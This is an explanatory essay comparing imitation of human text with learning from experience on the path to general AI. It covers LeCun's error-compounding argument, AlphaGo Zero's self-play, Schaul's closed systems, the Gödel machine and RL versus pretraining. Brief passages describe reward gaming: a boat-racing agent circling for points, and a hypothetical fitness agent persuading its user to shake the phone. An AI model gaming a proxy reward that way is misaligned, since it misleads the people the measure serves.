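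A model may still represent more than its output states. People in a flat-Earth world would write about ships disappearing hull first, the Earth's round shadow on the Moon during an eclipse, and unfamiliar stars in the south. A round Earth explains all three, so a model that represented one would predict sailors' logs and eclipse reports better, even if its output still described the Earth as flat whenever its sources did. Work by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues provides some evidence for this kind of inference. They trained a language model only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, and it could sometimes write out the function's code. Abram Demski cites this work in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen.

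But inference from the record works only if the record contains enough clues, and perhaps nobody has made the decisive measurement. Silver argues convincingly that discovery can require new observations, but he doesn't show that the observer would do better without having read anything. A model that can request a telescope reading is not the isolated system he describes. Silver goes further in his own work. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that he sees language models as fundamentally limited because they are built on human knowledge.

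### Is text too thin?

LeCun thinks text carries too little information about the world, and his Harvard slides compare a language model's training text with what a young child sees. The model is trained on 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each, or 20 trillion bytes, which would take a person about 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has some 2 million optic nerve fibres, each carrying about 10 bytes a second. The child has therefore received about 1.1 quadrillion bytes, over 50 times as much as the model. That is still about 17 times as much as the 33 trillion tokens DeepSeek-AI has since used.

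Counting bytes exaggerates the difference between a child's visual input and a model's training text. What a child sees at one moment is almost the same as what it saw a moment earlier, while a page about plate tectonics sums up centuries of observation. Children born blind receive none of this visual data and still learn to reason. The comparison also suggests another weakness in the model, which LeCun may not have intended to raise. If 170,000 years of reading is too little, the problem may be how the model learns rather than how much data it gets.

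LeCun has a stronger argument when he says that most human and animal knowledge isn't verbal. People rarely write down how hard to grip a wet glass or how a shirt falls when you drop it. A robot clearing a dinner table needs to know these things. Whether a general intelligence needs to know them depends on how it is defined, and this report's definition covers only intellectual tasks.

His alternative learns from video and other sensory data. He argues that predicting every pixel of a video doesn't work well because much of the detail is unpredictable, so his Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA, predicts an abstract summary of what comes next. Transformer reports that a robot using one version, V-JEPA 2, moved specific objects on command without having seen them before. The same article quotes Oliver Cameron, who runs a world-model company called Odyssey, comparing today's general-purpose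 world models to GPT-2. These models will need far more data, ideally first-person video of ordinary tasks. Such video is so scarce that companies are paying people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry, whereas developers of language models already had a great deal of text.

### Compounding errors

LeCun's best-known objection is a calculation. Let e be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If n is the number of tokens, then

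P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If each step is right 99% of the time, the probability of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and for 1,000 steps it is about 0.004%. LeCun concluded in 2024 that auto-regressive LLMs were "doomed" without a major redesign, and he repeated this at New York University in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

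Researchers who taught robots and cars by demonstration had already studied a related problem. A program that copies a careful driver is trained only on the situations the driver gets into. If it drifts towards the kerb, the demonstrations hardly cover its new situation, so it is more likely to make another mistake. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a bound on how much worse than the demonstrator such a learner can do. Let ε be the learner's average probability of error per step in the situations the demonstrator visits, and let each bad step add a loss of at most 1. Over T steps, the learner's expected total loss is then at most T²ε more than the demonstrator's.

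The square arises because an early mistake can spoil every later step. At each of the T steps, the learner has a chance of about ε of leaving the demonstrator's path. If it never gets back, all the remaining steps are bad, and there are T/2 of them on average. The expected number of bad steps is therefore about T × ε × T/2, or T²ε/2, which is within the bound. With ε = 0.001, a learner that never recovers can expect about 5 bad steps in a task of 100 steps and about 19 in a task of 200, so doubling the length of the task almost quadruples the number of bad steps.

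Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published a remedy in 2011. They let the learner act, asked the demonstrator what to do in the situations the learner reached, and trained the learner on those answers as well. If mistakes are recoverable, the extra cost then grows roughly in proportion to T rather than T². So the quadratic bound reflects a lack of practice at recovering, and doesn't follow merely from producing one action, or one token, after another.

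LeCun's formula needs stronger assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three: the error rate is the same at every position, the errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. LeCun told the interviewer Lex Fridman that independence was a strong assumption, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025) in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* disputes another step in the argument, that generated text must become incoherent or false because it drifts away from the training data.

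The result changes greatly if we don't assume that errors are permanent. In each row of this table, the system makes a mistake on 1% of steps.

| What happens after a mistake | On track after 100 steps | On track after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The system never corrects it | 37% | 0.004% |
| The system corrects nine mistakes in ten immediately and the rest never | 90% | 37% |
| The system has a 20% chance of getting back on track at each later step | 95% | 95% |

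Correcting nine mistakes in ten lets the system go ten times as far, but its chances still shrink towards zero as the task gets longer. In the last row, they settle at 0.20/(0.20 + 0.01), or about 95%. If the system can retry each step until a perfect checker accepts it, it needs about 101 attempts to complete 100 steps correctly.

Miranda proposes measuring how success falls with length when a model works with a checker, to find out which pattern real systems follow, but gives no results. The recovery rate would certainly vary, since a bad line of code is easier to undo than a payment sent to the wrong account. A model that made a mistake because it misunderstood the problem may also misunderstand it when it checks. LeCun's formula therefore doesn't prove that these models are doomed, though it explains why long tasks depend so heavily on noticing errors.

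### The products of thought without the process

Benson-Tilsen bases his objection on a distinction between ideas that arise in a person's own thinking, which he calls originary, and ideas that the person copies. An originary idea needn't be new to the world. He argues that children mostly work out for themselves what a chair is and then attach the word to it. He thinks language models copy the concept, and that the ability to gain originary ideas is what matters for AGI.

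Human writing is a poor record of that ability. A published proof may contain a clever substitution, but not the many that failed or the habits of mind that led the author to abandon them. A few mathematicians, such as George Pólya and Jacques Hadamard, wrote about how they worked, but most did not, and nobody can observe all of their own thinking. As Benson-Tilsen puts it, "The discovery process isn't trained." Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a related argument about whether a model can learn to keep learning by imitating people who keep learning.

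Demski agrees that text prediction alone is limited by what people can write in quantity, but argues that each later kind of training raises the limit. With RL from human feedback, the limit is people's ability to recognise a better answer, which often exceeds their ability to write one. With automatic checking, the limit is what developers can test. RL on checked answers can therefore teach a model methods of discovery that no author wrote down. This is a good reply for tasks that a computer can grade, but for other tasks it depends on those methods carrying over to them.

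Benson-Tilsen thinks the model in Treutlein's experiment only attached a label to a concept it already had. Demski worries that people who argue this way will keep redefining creativity as whatever AI can't yet do. Benson-Tilsen did predict, however, that over the next few years language models probably wouldn't come up on their own with many mathematical concepts as interesting as those mathematicians invent, do insightful science on their own, or match the models of the time with 300 times less training data. Coming up with interesting concepts is a harder test than proving a theorem someone else has stated, because the person who stated it has already chosen the concepts.

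On data, Demski pointed to the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on about as much language as a person learns from. Some of these models reached the level of GPT-2. Benson-Tilsen replied that this was still much worse than current models. Demski argued that researchers had achieved it on small budgets, so a larger effort might go much further.

They also drew different conclusions from the speed of recent progress. Benson-Tilsen compared it to water rising behind a dam because somebody has opened another dam upstream. The upstream dam represents the use of human data. He argued that it is now fully open, so past progress is a poor guide to the future. Demski thought the water might burst a second dam, because even an uncreative system that could find, combine and implement every published idea in AI would help researchers discover what was missing. But after working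 through what would have to happen before 2030, he lowered his probability of superintelligence by then from 50% to about 30%. Benson-Tilsen gave the leading companies' present work less than a 4% chance of leading to AGI by 2030.

### What reinforcement learning changes

The objection that a model has no goal applies only to training on text prediction alone, because RL gives the model a goal, at least during training. RL also weakens the argument from compounding errors, because it lets a model practise on its own mistakes, which Ross and his colleagues found was missing from imitation. RL only partly answers Benson-Tilsen's objection, because it can reinforce a way of discovering something only if the model sometimes succeeds.

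Silver's argument still applies to some kinds of RL, but not all. In a flat-Earth world, human raters would prefer answers that called the Earth flat, so RL from human feedback would strengthen the error. A proof checker wouldn't correct it either, because the shape of the Earth isn't a theorem. To correct it, the reward would have to come from a measurement, such as whether a ship arrived where the model said it would. RL with checkable answers also doesn't resolve LeCun's worry about text, because, as Transformer points out, it mainly refines how models reason with what they learned in pretraining.

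Sutton's further objection applies to both kinds of training. He says gradient descent finds a solution to the problems in the training data, but when several solutions would work, nothing in it favours the one that will also work on new problems. Training on something new can even destroy what a network had learned before. Branwen's addition example suggests an answer, since large and varied data leaves fewer ways to succeed without a general method. Sutton replies that if only one solution gets everything right, finding it doesn't count as generalising. Patel then offers coding agents as a harder case for Sutton. Many designs would meet a given specification, yet the agents increasingly choose ones that programmers like. Sutton credits the researchers, who adjust their systems until the systems generalise well. He may be right, but developers could keep making such adjustments for a long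 time.

He also argues that the world is too big for anyone to teach a system everything in advance. An employee becomes useful by learning how one company works and what particular clients want, and no training set could include all of that. More RL before release doesn't solve this problem if the weights are frozen afterwards.

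## The case for systems that improve themselves

Some critics of imitation would leave out human examples entirely and let a system produce its own. DeepMind did this for the board game Go with AlphaGo Zero in 2017. An earlier program, AlphaGo, had learned partly from human games and beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and learned only by playing itself, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

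### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero has one neural network, which takes a position and the recent moves that led to it and produces two outputs. The first, p, gives the probability of each possible move. The second, v, predicts the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). The weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

Before each move, the program improves on the network's suggestions by searching ahead. It runs 1,600 simulations. Each one starts at the current position and tries out moves until it reaches a position the search hasn't examined yet. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to the average for every move on the way there. At each step of a simulation, the program picks the move with the highest value of

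Q + c × P × √T / (1 + N)

Q is the average evaluation of the positions that simulations have reached through the move. P is the probability the network gave the move, N is the number of simulations that have included it, and T is the number that have included any move from that position. The constant c sets the weight of the second part. That part shrinks each time a simulation includes the move, so the search starts with the moves the network rated most probable and gradually shifts to those with the highest Q.

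Suppose there are only two sensible moves, and the network gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2. After 100 simulations, 80 have tried A, with an average evaluation of 0.4, and 20 have tried B, with an average of 0.6. If c is 1, A scores 0.4 + 0.8 × 10/81, or about 0.50, and B scores 0.6 + 0.2 × 10/21, or about 0.70. The next simulation therefore tries B. If the averages stay the same, B will have received about 90% of the visits after 1,600 simulations, even though the network initially gave it a probability of only 0.2.

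The program uses these shares of visits, written π, to choose its move. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, and every position becomes a training example. Gradient descent then adjusts the network to reduce this loss:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + k‖θ‖²

Here z is +1 if the player to move in that position went on to win and −1 if they lost, so the first term penalises a bad forecast. In the second term, π · log p is the sum, over all moves, of each move's share of visits times the logarithm of the network's probability for that move. In the last term, θ stands for all the network's weights, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and k is a small constant, 0.0001. This term keeps the weights small, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games.

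If the player in the example won and v was 0.4, the first term is 0.36. The second is 1.47, and it would fall to 0.33 if the network's probabilities matched those from the search. This second term is the same kind of penalty that language models train on, except that the target comes from a search instead of a human writer.

A better network strengthens the search, which then gives the network better targets. The results of the games keep this loop from drifting. If the network overrates a type of position, the program will steer towards it and lose, and those losses will lower the network's estimate. Silver and colleagues also tested each new version against the best one so far, and used it to generate games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games. An equally strong player would do that about one time in fifty.

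### Self-play against human games

The first version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days and played 4.9 million games, spending about 0.4 seconds on each move. After 36 hours it overtook the program that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that program by 100 games to 0, using 4 specialised processors to its opponent's 48.

To test what human games would have contributed, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. It chose the expert's move in 60.4% of test positions, better than any earlier reported result. At first it also played better than the self-taught program, but within 24 hours the self-taught program was beating it, even though the imitator remained better at predicting human moves. Training rewards an imitator for predicting an expert's mistakes but not for finding better moves, so it can improve at prediction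 without improving at Go.

This experiment compares self-play with imitation alone. Another program, AlphaGo Master, was trained more like today's language models. It started from human games, then used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, and beat top professionals 60–0 online. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat Master 89–11. Silver and colleagues also rated all the programs on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

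| Program | Learned from human games? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes, then self-play | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | Yes, then self-play | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, the 2015 version | Yes, then self-play | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |

Master also kept some hand-designed inputs and an older method of evaluating positions, so its defeat doesn't show how much the human games mattered. Those games certainly didn't limit Master to human ability. In Go, human data proved unnecessary, but the evidence that it does lasting harm is weak. The program still relied heavily on search. After 40 days of learning from its own searches, the network playing alone was over 2,000 points weaker than the network and search together, as the last row of the table shows.

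AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later preferred variations nobody had known. It learned ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, only much later in its training. DeepMind then built AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go, using 5,000 processors to generate the games.

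### Expert iteration

Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber independently described this kind of loop in 2017, using the board game Hex, and named it expert iteration. The expert is a slow search and the apprentice is a fast network. In each round, the expert uses the apprentice to search better, and the apprentice learns to imitate the expert. The method still relies on imitation, but the expert improves along with the apprentice. Silver and colleagues use the older name policy iteration, which covers any method that alternates between evaluating a way of acting and improving it.

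The loop keeps working as long as the search finds better moves than the network would have chosen alone and the network can learn to choose some of those moves itself. Several features of Go make this possible. The rules are exact, so the program can compute the position each move leads to and search entirely in simulation. The rules also determine who wins, so the program can't score well without winning. And simulated games take so little computation that the program can play millions.

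Another advantage of self-play is that the opponent is always about as strong as the learner. Each game has a winner, even when both sides play at random, so the learner gets a result it can learn from. A system that attempts a fixed set of hard problems may fail all of them and learn nothing, like the language model in the first section whose eight attempts all got the same score.

AlphaGo Zero also received some help from its designers. Silver and colleagues list the exact rules, a scoring method that works for unfinished games, a network shaped to fit a 19-by-19 grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing. DeepMind's later program MuZero did not need the exact rules for its search. It learned its own model of how positions change and searched with that, and it did about as well as AlphaZero at board games and also learned Atari video games. But MuZero still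 practised on games that a computer could run with little computation and score exactly.

### From games to an era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton propose extending this kind of learning to the world outside games. They argue that developers are running out of high-quality human data, and that important discoveries lie beyond what people already know. An agent that learns by acting doesn't have this problem, because it keeps producing new data, which becomes more advanced as the agent does. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*, they predict that agents will gain superhuman abilities mainly in this way, and that experience will eventually far outweigh human data.

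Unlike chatbots, the agents they have in mind would keep learning over months or years, so they could accept a setback today for a benefit next year. They would act through software, sensors and machines as well as conversation. They would plan by predicting the consequences of their actions, and might not reason the way people do. Their rewards would come from the results of their actions, whereas today's raters often judge an answer before anybody has tried it. An agent that learns only from people who read cake recipes, and never taste the cakes, will never find a recipe that looks wrong but tastes good.

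Sutton has also argued that discovery requires a system to produce variations, evaluate them and select the best. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports his view that generative AI imitates well but can't evaluate its own output, and so can't make real discoveries. AlphaGo Zero does all three, trying different moves, evaluating them with its forecasts and the final results, and selecting among them through search. Sutton's criticism is fair for a text predictor working alone, but weaker for a model that works with a proof checker, which can evaluate the model's output.

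### Who supplies the reward?

Outside games, somebody has to decide what counts as success. Exam results, profits, error rates and carbon dioxide levels can all be measured, but the measurements alone don't determine which should go up or down. Silver and Sutton propose letting the user state a goal and having a second neural network turn it into a combination of measurements. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine resting heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. If the user is unhappy with the results, the network adjusts the combination. The system would then learn mostly on its own, guided by a small amount of human judgement.

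Rewarding an agent for improving measurements could work well when the measurements are quick to take and hard to fake. In Go, winning is the goal itself, so a program that gets better at winning is doing what its designers want. Heart rates and step counts are only proxies for fitness, and the harder an agent works to raise them, the more likely it is to find a way that doesn't improve fitness. An agent rewarded for recorded steps, for example, could succeed by persuading its user to shake the phone. The user can correct the reward only after noticing the problem.

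Many goals can't be measured quickly. A government may not know for ten years whether a school reform worked, and even then people will disagree about what caused the results. Mediafax's *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență”* reports that Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind, in an essay on how AI might advance beyond human level, warns that self-improvement can stall when evaluation isn't reliable enough. This is the most serious difficulty for the approach. It also affects developers who start with human text, though they can at least use the text to learn roughly what people want.

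### The big world and the OaK architecture

Sutton's view that the world is too big for anyone to teach in advance is called the big world hypothesis. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and his former student Khurram Javed argue that the world is vastly more complex than any one agent because it contains many others. An agent's knowledge of the world will therefore always be a rough approximation that needs adjusting to wherever the agent is.

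For the same reason, Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake". A program that generates such data contains only a small, partly wrong version of the world. Javed adds that people still have to decide which data is worth generating. His example is a drone that navigates by echoes, as bats do. Engineers could build a simulator for it, but they would first have to solve most of the problem themselves. They wouldn't have to if the drone learned from its own flights. When the interviewer points out that self-driving companies have used simulation successfully, Javed replies that engineers had to keep correcting the simulators after comparing them with real roads. He also wants agents to learn from simulators, but ones they build and correct themselves.

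His argument shows that simulators require human labour, but that labour can still be worthwhile. A driving simulator is useful long before it is perfect, and the engineers' work on it benefits every car in the fleet. The big world hypothesis is more convincing about what happens after release, when an agent meets something that nobody thought to simulate.

Sutton's plan for such an agent is called OaK, short for Options and Knowledge. An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as walking to a door and stopping there. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk by Sutton, lists three features. Every part of the system learns all the time. Every weight has its own learning rate, which the system also learns. And the system keeps creating new concepts in five steps, which a warehouse robot can illustrate:

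- It constructs a feature, such as a signal that it is next to a charging point.
- It sets itself the task of making that feature true.
- It learns an option that does this, in this case a way of getting to a charger from wherever it is.
- It learns a model of the option, which predicts where it will end up, how long the trip will take and how much battery it will use.
- It plans with the model, so it can weigh "recharge, then fetch the parcel" against the reverse without considering every turn of its wheels.

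The agent then uses the results of planning to judge which features are worth keeping and what to build from them. Sutton hopes this could let an agent progress from simple sensations to abstract ideas without anybody choosing the ideas for it. But *Rich Sutton's OaK Architecture Summary* (2025) describes OaK as a conceptual framework, not a specific algorithm. Sutton has said that two essential parts are missing: a reliable way for deep networks to keep learning, and a good way of generating new features, which the first of the five steps requires.

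### Improvement inside a closed system

Sutton's agents improve through contact with the world. In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024), Tom Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, considers how far a system could improve without that contact. He defines a closed system as one that takes in nothing from outside. The system contains an agent that learns, and an observer outside the system judges whether the agent is getting better. The observer can't pass this judgement back in, so the agent has to learn from a substitute within the system, such as a reward function.

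He argues that an agent in a closed system can master any ability if it meets three conditions.

- **Feedback.** The substitute has to contain enough information to learn from and has to keep agreeing with the observer's judgement. Reinforcement learning can correct an agent's behaviour, but it can't correct a faulty reward.
- **Coverage.** The agent generates its own experience, so it has to keep exploring everything the observer cares about. Good feedback is no help with situations the agent never gets into.
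- **Scale.** The system needs enough memory and computing power. Schaul expects this to matter less as computers improve.

Schaul's example is an agent that tries to prove mathematical theorems. The system contains a proof checker and a collection of unproved statements, and it gives the agent a reward of 1 for each new proof of one of them. The agent can also invent lemmas, smaller results that help to prove larger ones, and add them to a library. As the library grows, the agent can prove harder theorems, perhaps eventually the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. Schaul points out that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty with feedback because the checker is never wrong.

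Self-play can leave gaps in a program's skill. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that had learned mainly through self-play. The opponent eventually beat a superhuman version of KataGo in more than 97% of games by exploiting its misjudgement of ring-shaped groups of stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the same method and won 14 of 15 games against another top program. KataGo had trained on millions of games with perfect feedback, but those games had seldom produced such positions.

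For language, Schaul proposes many small games instead of one universal test. He defines a language game as a set of rules for exchanging text that ends with a score for each player, as in a negotiation or a debate. A reliable score is easier to write for one narrow game than for good thinking in general. A process he calls a meta-critic would choose which games to play and drop any that did more harm than good. This makes the feedback problem easier but doesn't remove it, because the meta-critic also needs a standard of good and harm that stays in line with the observer's. Schaul accepts that no current way of training language models gives feedback good enough for this kind of learning.

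Schaul asks readers to imagine a circle of philosophers who talk undisturbed for thousands of years. They might get very far in mathematics and logic, but they couldn't find out the mass of an electron, or whether a ship that sailed west came back from the east. Silver's flat-Earth argument therefore applies to Schaul's closed systems as well as to language models, even if those systems use no human text.

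### The Gödel machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber set out a formal ideal of self-improvement, which he named the Gödel machine after the logician Kurt Gödel. It is a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for rewrites. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its code, its environment and its utility, meaning the reward it is trying to collect. It then searches for proofs and makes a rewrite only after proving that

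expected utility of switching now > expected utility of continuing to search

The right-hand side accounts for any better rewrite the machine might find by waiting. A proof therefore shows both that the change is an improvement and that making it now is better than waiting for another. If the axioms are true, the machine never makes a change that it should have expected to turn out worse than waiting.

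It is hard to see how anyone could build a useful machine that changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Nobody can write down axioms that describe a hospital or a city accurately enough to prove what a change of code would do there. Even with such axioms, proofs about complicated programs are extremely hard to find, and the machine might search for longer than the universe has existed without changing anything. Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. These may include statements that particular rewrites are improvements, and the machine would have to pass over those rewrites.

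AlphaGo Zero's 400-game match serves a similar purpose, and it is practical because it doesn't require an endless search. The match doesn't prove that the new network is better, and it will occasionally let through one that isn't. Recent programs that rewrite their own code also rely on tests instead of proofs, though they start from language models.

### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has the more radical plan. Index Ventures' *The Superlearner* says its system will eventually rediscover language, science and mathematics from its own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* rules out pretraining and imitation and says the agent will learn "in a world built to teach it". Both firms have invested in the company, so their descriptions indicate what it intends to do but are not evidence that the plan will work.

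Investors valued Ineffable Intelligence at $5 billion in April 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*. Four of the six new cofounders had worked with Silver at DeepMind. In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, including Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. These announcements contain no experimental results, so AlphaGo Zero and its successors remain the main evidence for the company's approach.

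Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026 and published a first piece of research at the same time, described in The Next Web's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026). It deals with an agent that learns from a continuous stream of experience, much of which is noise. Ordinary gradient descent changes each weight by

step size × error × input

and the simplest version uses the same step size for every weight. Suppose a program predicts a café's sales of iced coffee from the temperature and from a random number. The random number is useless, but whenever the prediction is wrong, gradient descent changes its weight along with the other one. The weight never settles, and it keeps adding errors to later predictions.

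In 1992 Sutton published an algorithm called IDBD, which gives each weight its own step size. When recent changes to a weight have mostly gone in the same direction, the algorithm increases the step size, since the weight is probably moving toward a better value. When the changes keep reversing, it reduces the step size. With IDBD, the café program would soon almost stop adjusting the weight for the random number. Oak Lab's new version, NetworkIDBD, extends this idea to neural networks. The Next Web reports that in the lab's own tests, NetworkIDBD learned the real pattern, while ordinary gradient descent failed to distinguish it from the noise.

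This result concerns one component of OaK, the separate learning rate for each weight. Oak Lab says its methods need far less computing power and energy than current ones because they learn one step at a time and don't store past data. Its long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. A method for telling signal from noise is still a long way from that goal.

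The two companies also disagree about where an agent should learn, although Silver was once Sutton's student. Ineffable plans to have its agent learn in a world that people build for it, which is close to what Sutton and Javed object to. In a simulated world, an agent can learn only what the builders put there, on purpose or by accident. It could still learn a lot about planning, mechanics or mathematics, because simple rules, like those of Go, can have consequences that nobody foresaw. But it couldn't learn chemistry unless the builders included it, and then it would also learn their mistakes. An agent that learns from real experience doesn't have that limit, but it learns slowly.

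### What starting from nothing costs

If its games averaged 200 moves, AlphaGo Zero played about a billion moves in three days of practice and ran some 1.6 trillion simulations to choose them. At 0.4 seconds a move, one machine playing one game at a time would have taken about 12 years. DeepMind finished in three days because it could run many games at once. If each move had been an hour-long laboratory experiment, the programme would have needed over 100,000 years of laboratory time.

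Self-improvement is also harder to start outside two-player games. Random play at Go always produces a winner to learn from, but random typing almost never produces a proof. If a short proof takes 20 symbols from an alphabet of 50, a random attempt has about one chance in 10³⁴ of matching it. Designers can provide easier problems first, but choosing and ordering those problems is another way of supplying human knowledge.

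Silver and three of Ineffable's new cofounders ran into this difficulty when they worked on AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II. The game had a simulator and a clear winner, but the team still began by training AlphaStar to imitate recorded human games, because a player who presses buttons at random is very unlikely to find a workable strategy. Language poses a different problem, because any language a group of agents developed on their own wouldn't be English. They would need to learn from people before anyone could ask them a question.

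Sutton is less opposed to prior knowledge than Silver's plan suggests. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he says there is nothing wrong with it and that it and learning "should be friends". He objects that researchers who value human knowledge have tended to neglect learning. He also expects future developers to copy an experienced agent and let the copy continue learning, so that nobody would have to repeat the early stages. Ineffable would still have to go through those stages once, while a developer who starts with human text gets much of the same knowledge from pretraining.

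## The middle view: human text first, then trial and error

A developer can train a model on human text first and then let it learn from its own attempts. Patel defends this combination in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, his reply to Sutton. He grants that developers use most of a model's computing power to run it for users, that the model learns nothing from this, and that people build the tasks models practise on in RL. But he argues that imitation and learning from experience are compatible. He cares less about whether a text predictor has a true model of the world than about whether it helps a system start learning from results.

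In a talk in December 2024, Sutskever compared training text to fossil fuel, because there is only one internet and developers are using it up. Patel adds that fossil fuels won't last, but he thinks no society could have gone from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels and fusion plants without a cheap, plentiful fuel in between. Human text may play the same role for AI. The comparison shows that a limited resource can be worth using, but not that experience will be able to take over from text.

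Neither Sutskever nor Hassabis is relying on text prediction alone. Sutskever sees a new age of research like the one he dates from 2012 to 2020, "just with big computers", as Transformer quotes him. Hassabis thinks existing techniques might reach AGI "with some innovation" if no big idea is missing.

Text may also help with choosing a reward. An early OpenAI agent that learned a boat-racing game by RL drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, told the publication Transformer that models trained on a huge sample of human writing pick up roughly normal human values, which developers can then adjust. Training on text about boat races gives a model some information about what the designers wanted, though RL could still teach it to collect points.

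### What text provides that reward can't

Patel describes next-token prediction as RL with one-token episodes, where the reward depends on how well the model predicted the writer's choice. This comparison helps show how the two are similar, but it hides an important difference.

Suppose a model picks a token at random according to its probabilities and gets a reward of 1 if it matches the one the writer used. Its average reward is p, the probability it gave that token, so RL adjusts the weights to raise p. Pretraining adjusts them to raise log p. The slope of log p is the slope of p divided by p, so when p is one in a million, the slope pretraining follows is a million times steeper. Pretraining can use this slope because the text supplies the right token, whereas in RL the model has to produce that token by chance before it gets any reward.

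RL with verifiable rewards has the same difficulty with whole solutions. Suppose the problem is to find the smallest positive whole number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 7.

1. The model writes eight solutions. It picks each token partly at random, so they differ.
2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, 17. One solution tries 3, 10 and 17 in turn, reaches the right answer and gets a reward of 1. The other seven get 0.
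3. With an average reward of 0.125 and a standard deviation of about 0.33, the scoring method from the first section gives the right solution about 2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38. Training then adjusts the weights according to these scores.

Every token in a solution gets the same score, so a lucky guess at the right answer is rewarded as much as a sound argument, and good steps in a failed solution become less likely. The reward also contains very little information. Patel points out that an attempt may take tens of thousands of tokens and yield about one bit. If the model succeeds one time in four, the result provides about 0.8 bits on average. If it succeeds one time in a hundred, the average is only about 0.08 bits.

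The model still learns nothing from a problem when all eight attempts fail. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that this happens most often on the problems a model would have to solve to extend its abilities. A model that solves a problem one time in a thousand has less than a 1% chance of getting it right in eight attempts. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Foster and colleagues that RL often can't succeed unless the starting model already has a reasonable chance of producing good answers. This is the best argument for starting with text, because pretraining can raise that chance from almost zero to a level where reward is useful.

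A partial workaround is to count each failure as −1 and not subtract the average score, so that eight failures make all eight wrong solutions less likely. But the model still gets no indication of what the right solution is.

### Does RL add abilities?

RL clearly improves test scores, but the middle view needs more than that. If experience is to take a model beyond its training text, RL has to add abilities and not just make existing ones more reliable. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

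pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1% and k = 256, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%. A model that nearly always fails on a single attempt may therefore already be able to solve the problem. Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, while pass@256 gives a rough idea of which problems it can solve at all.

RL can improve one and harm the other. This table shows an invented test with two problems.

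| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

RL has made the model almost three times as likely to succeed on a single attempt, but the model can no longer solve problem B.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion, each before and after RL. The RL versions did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of technical questions, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems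 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

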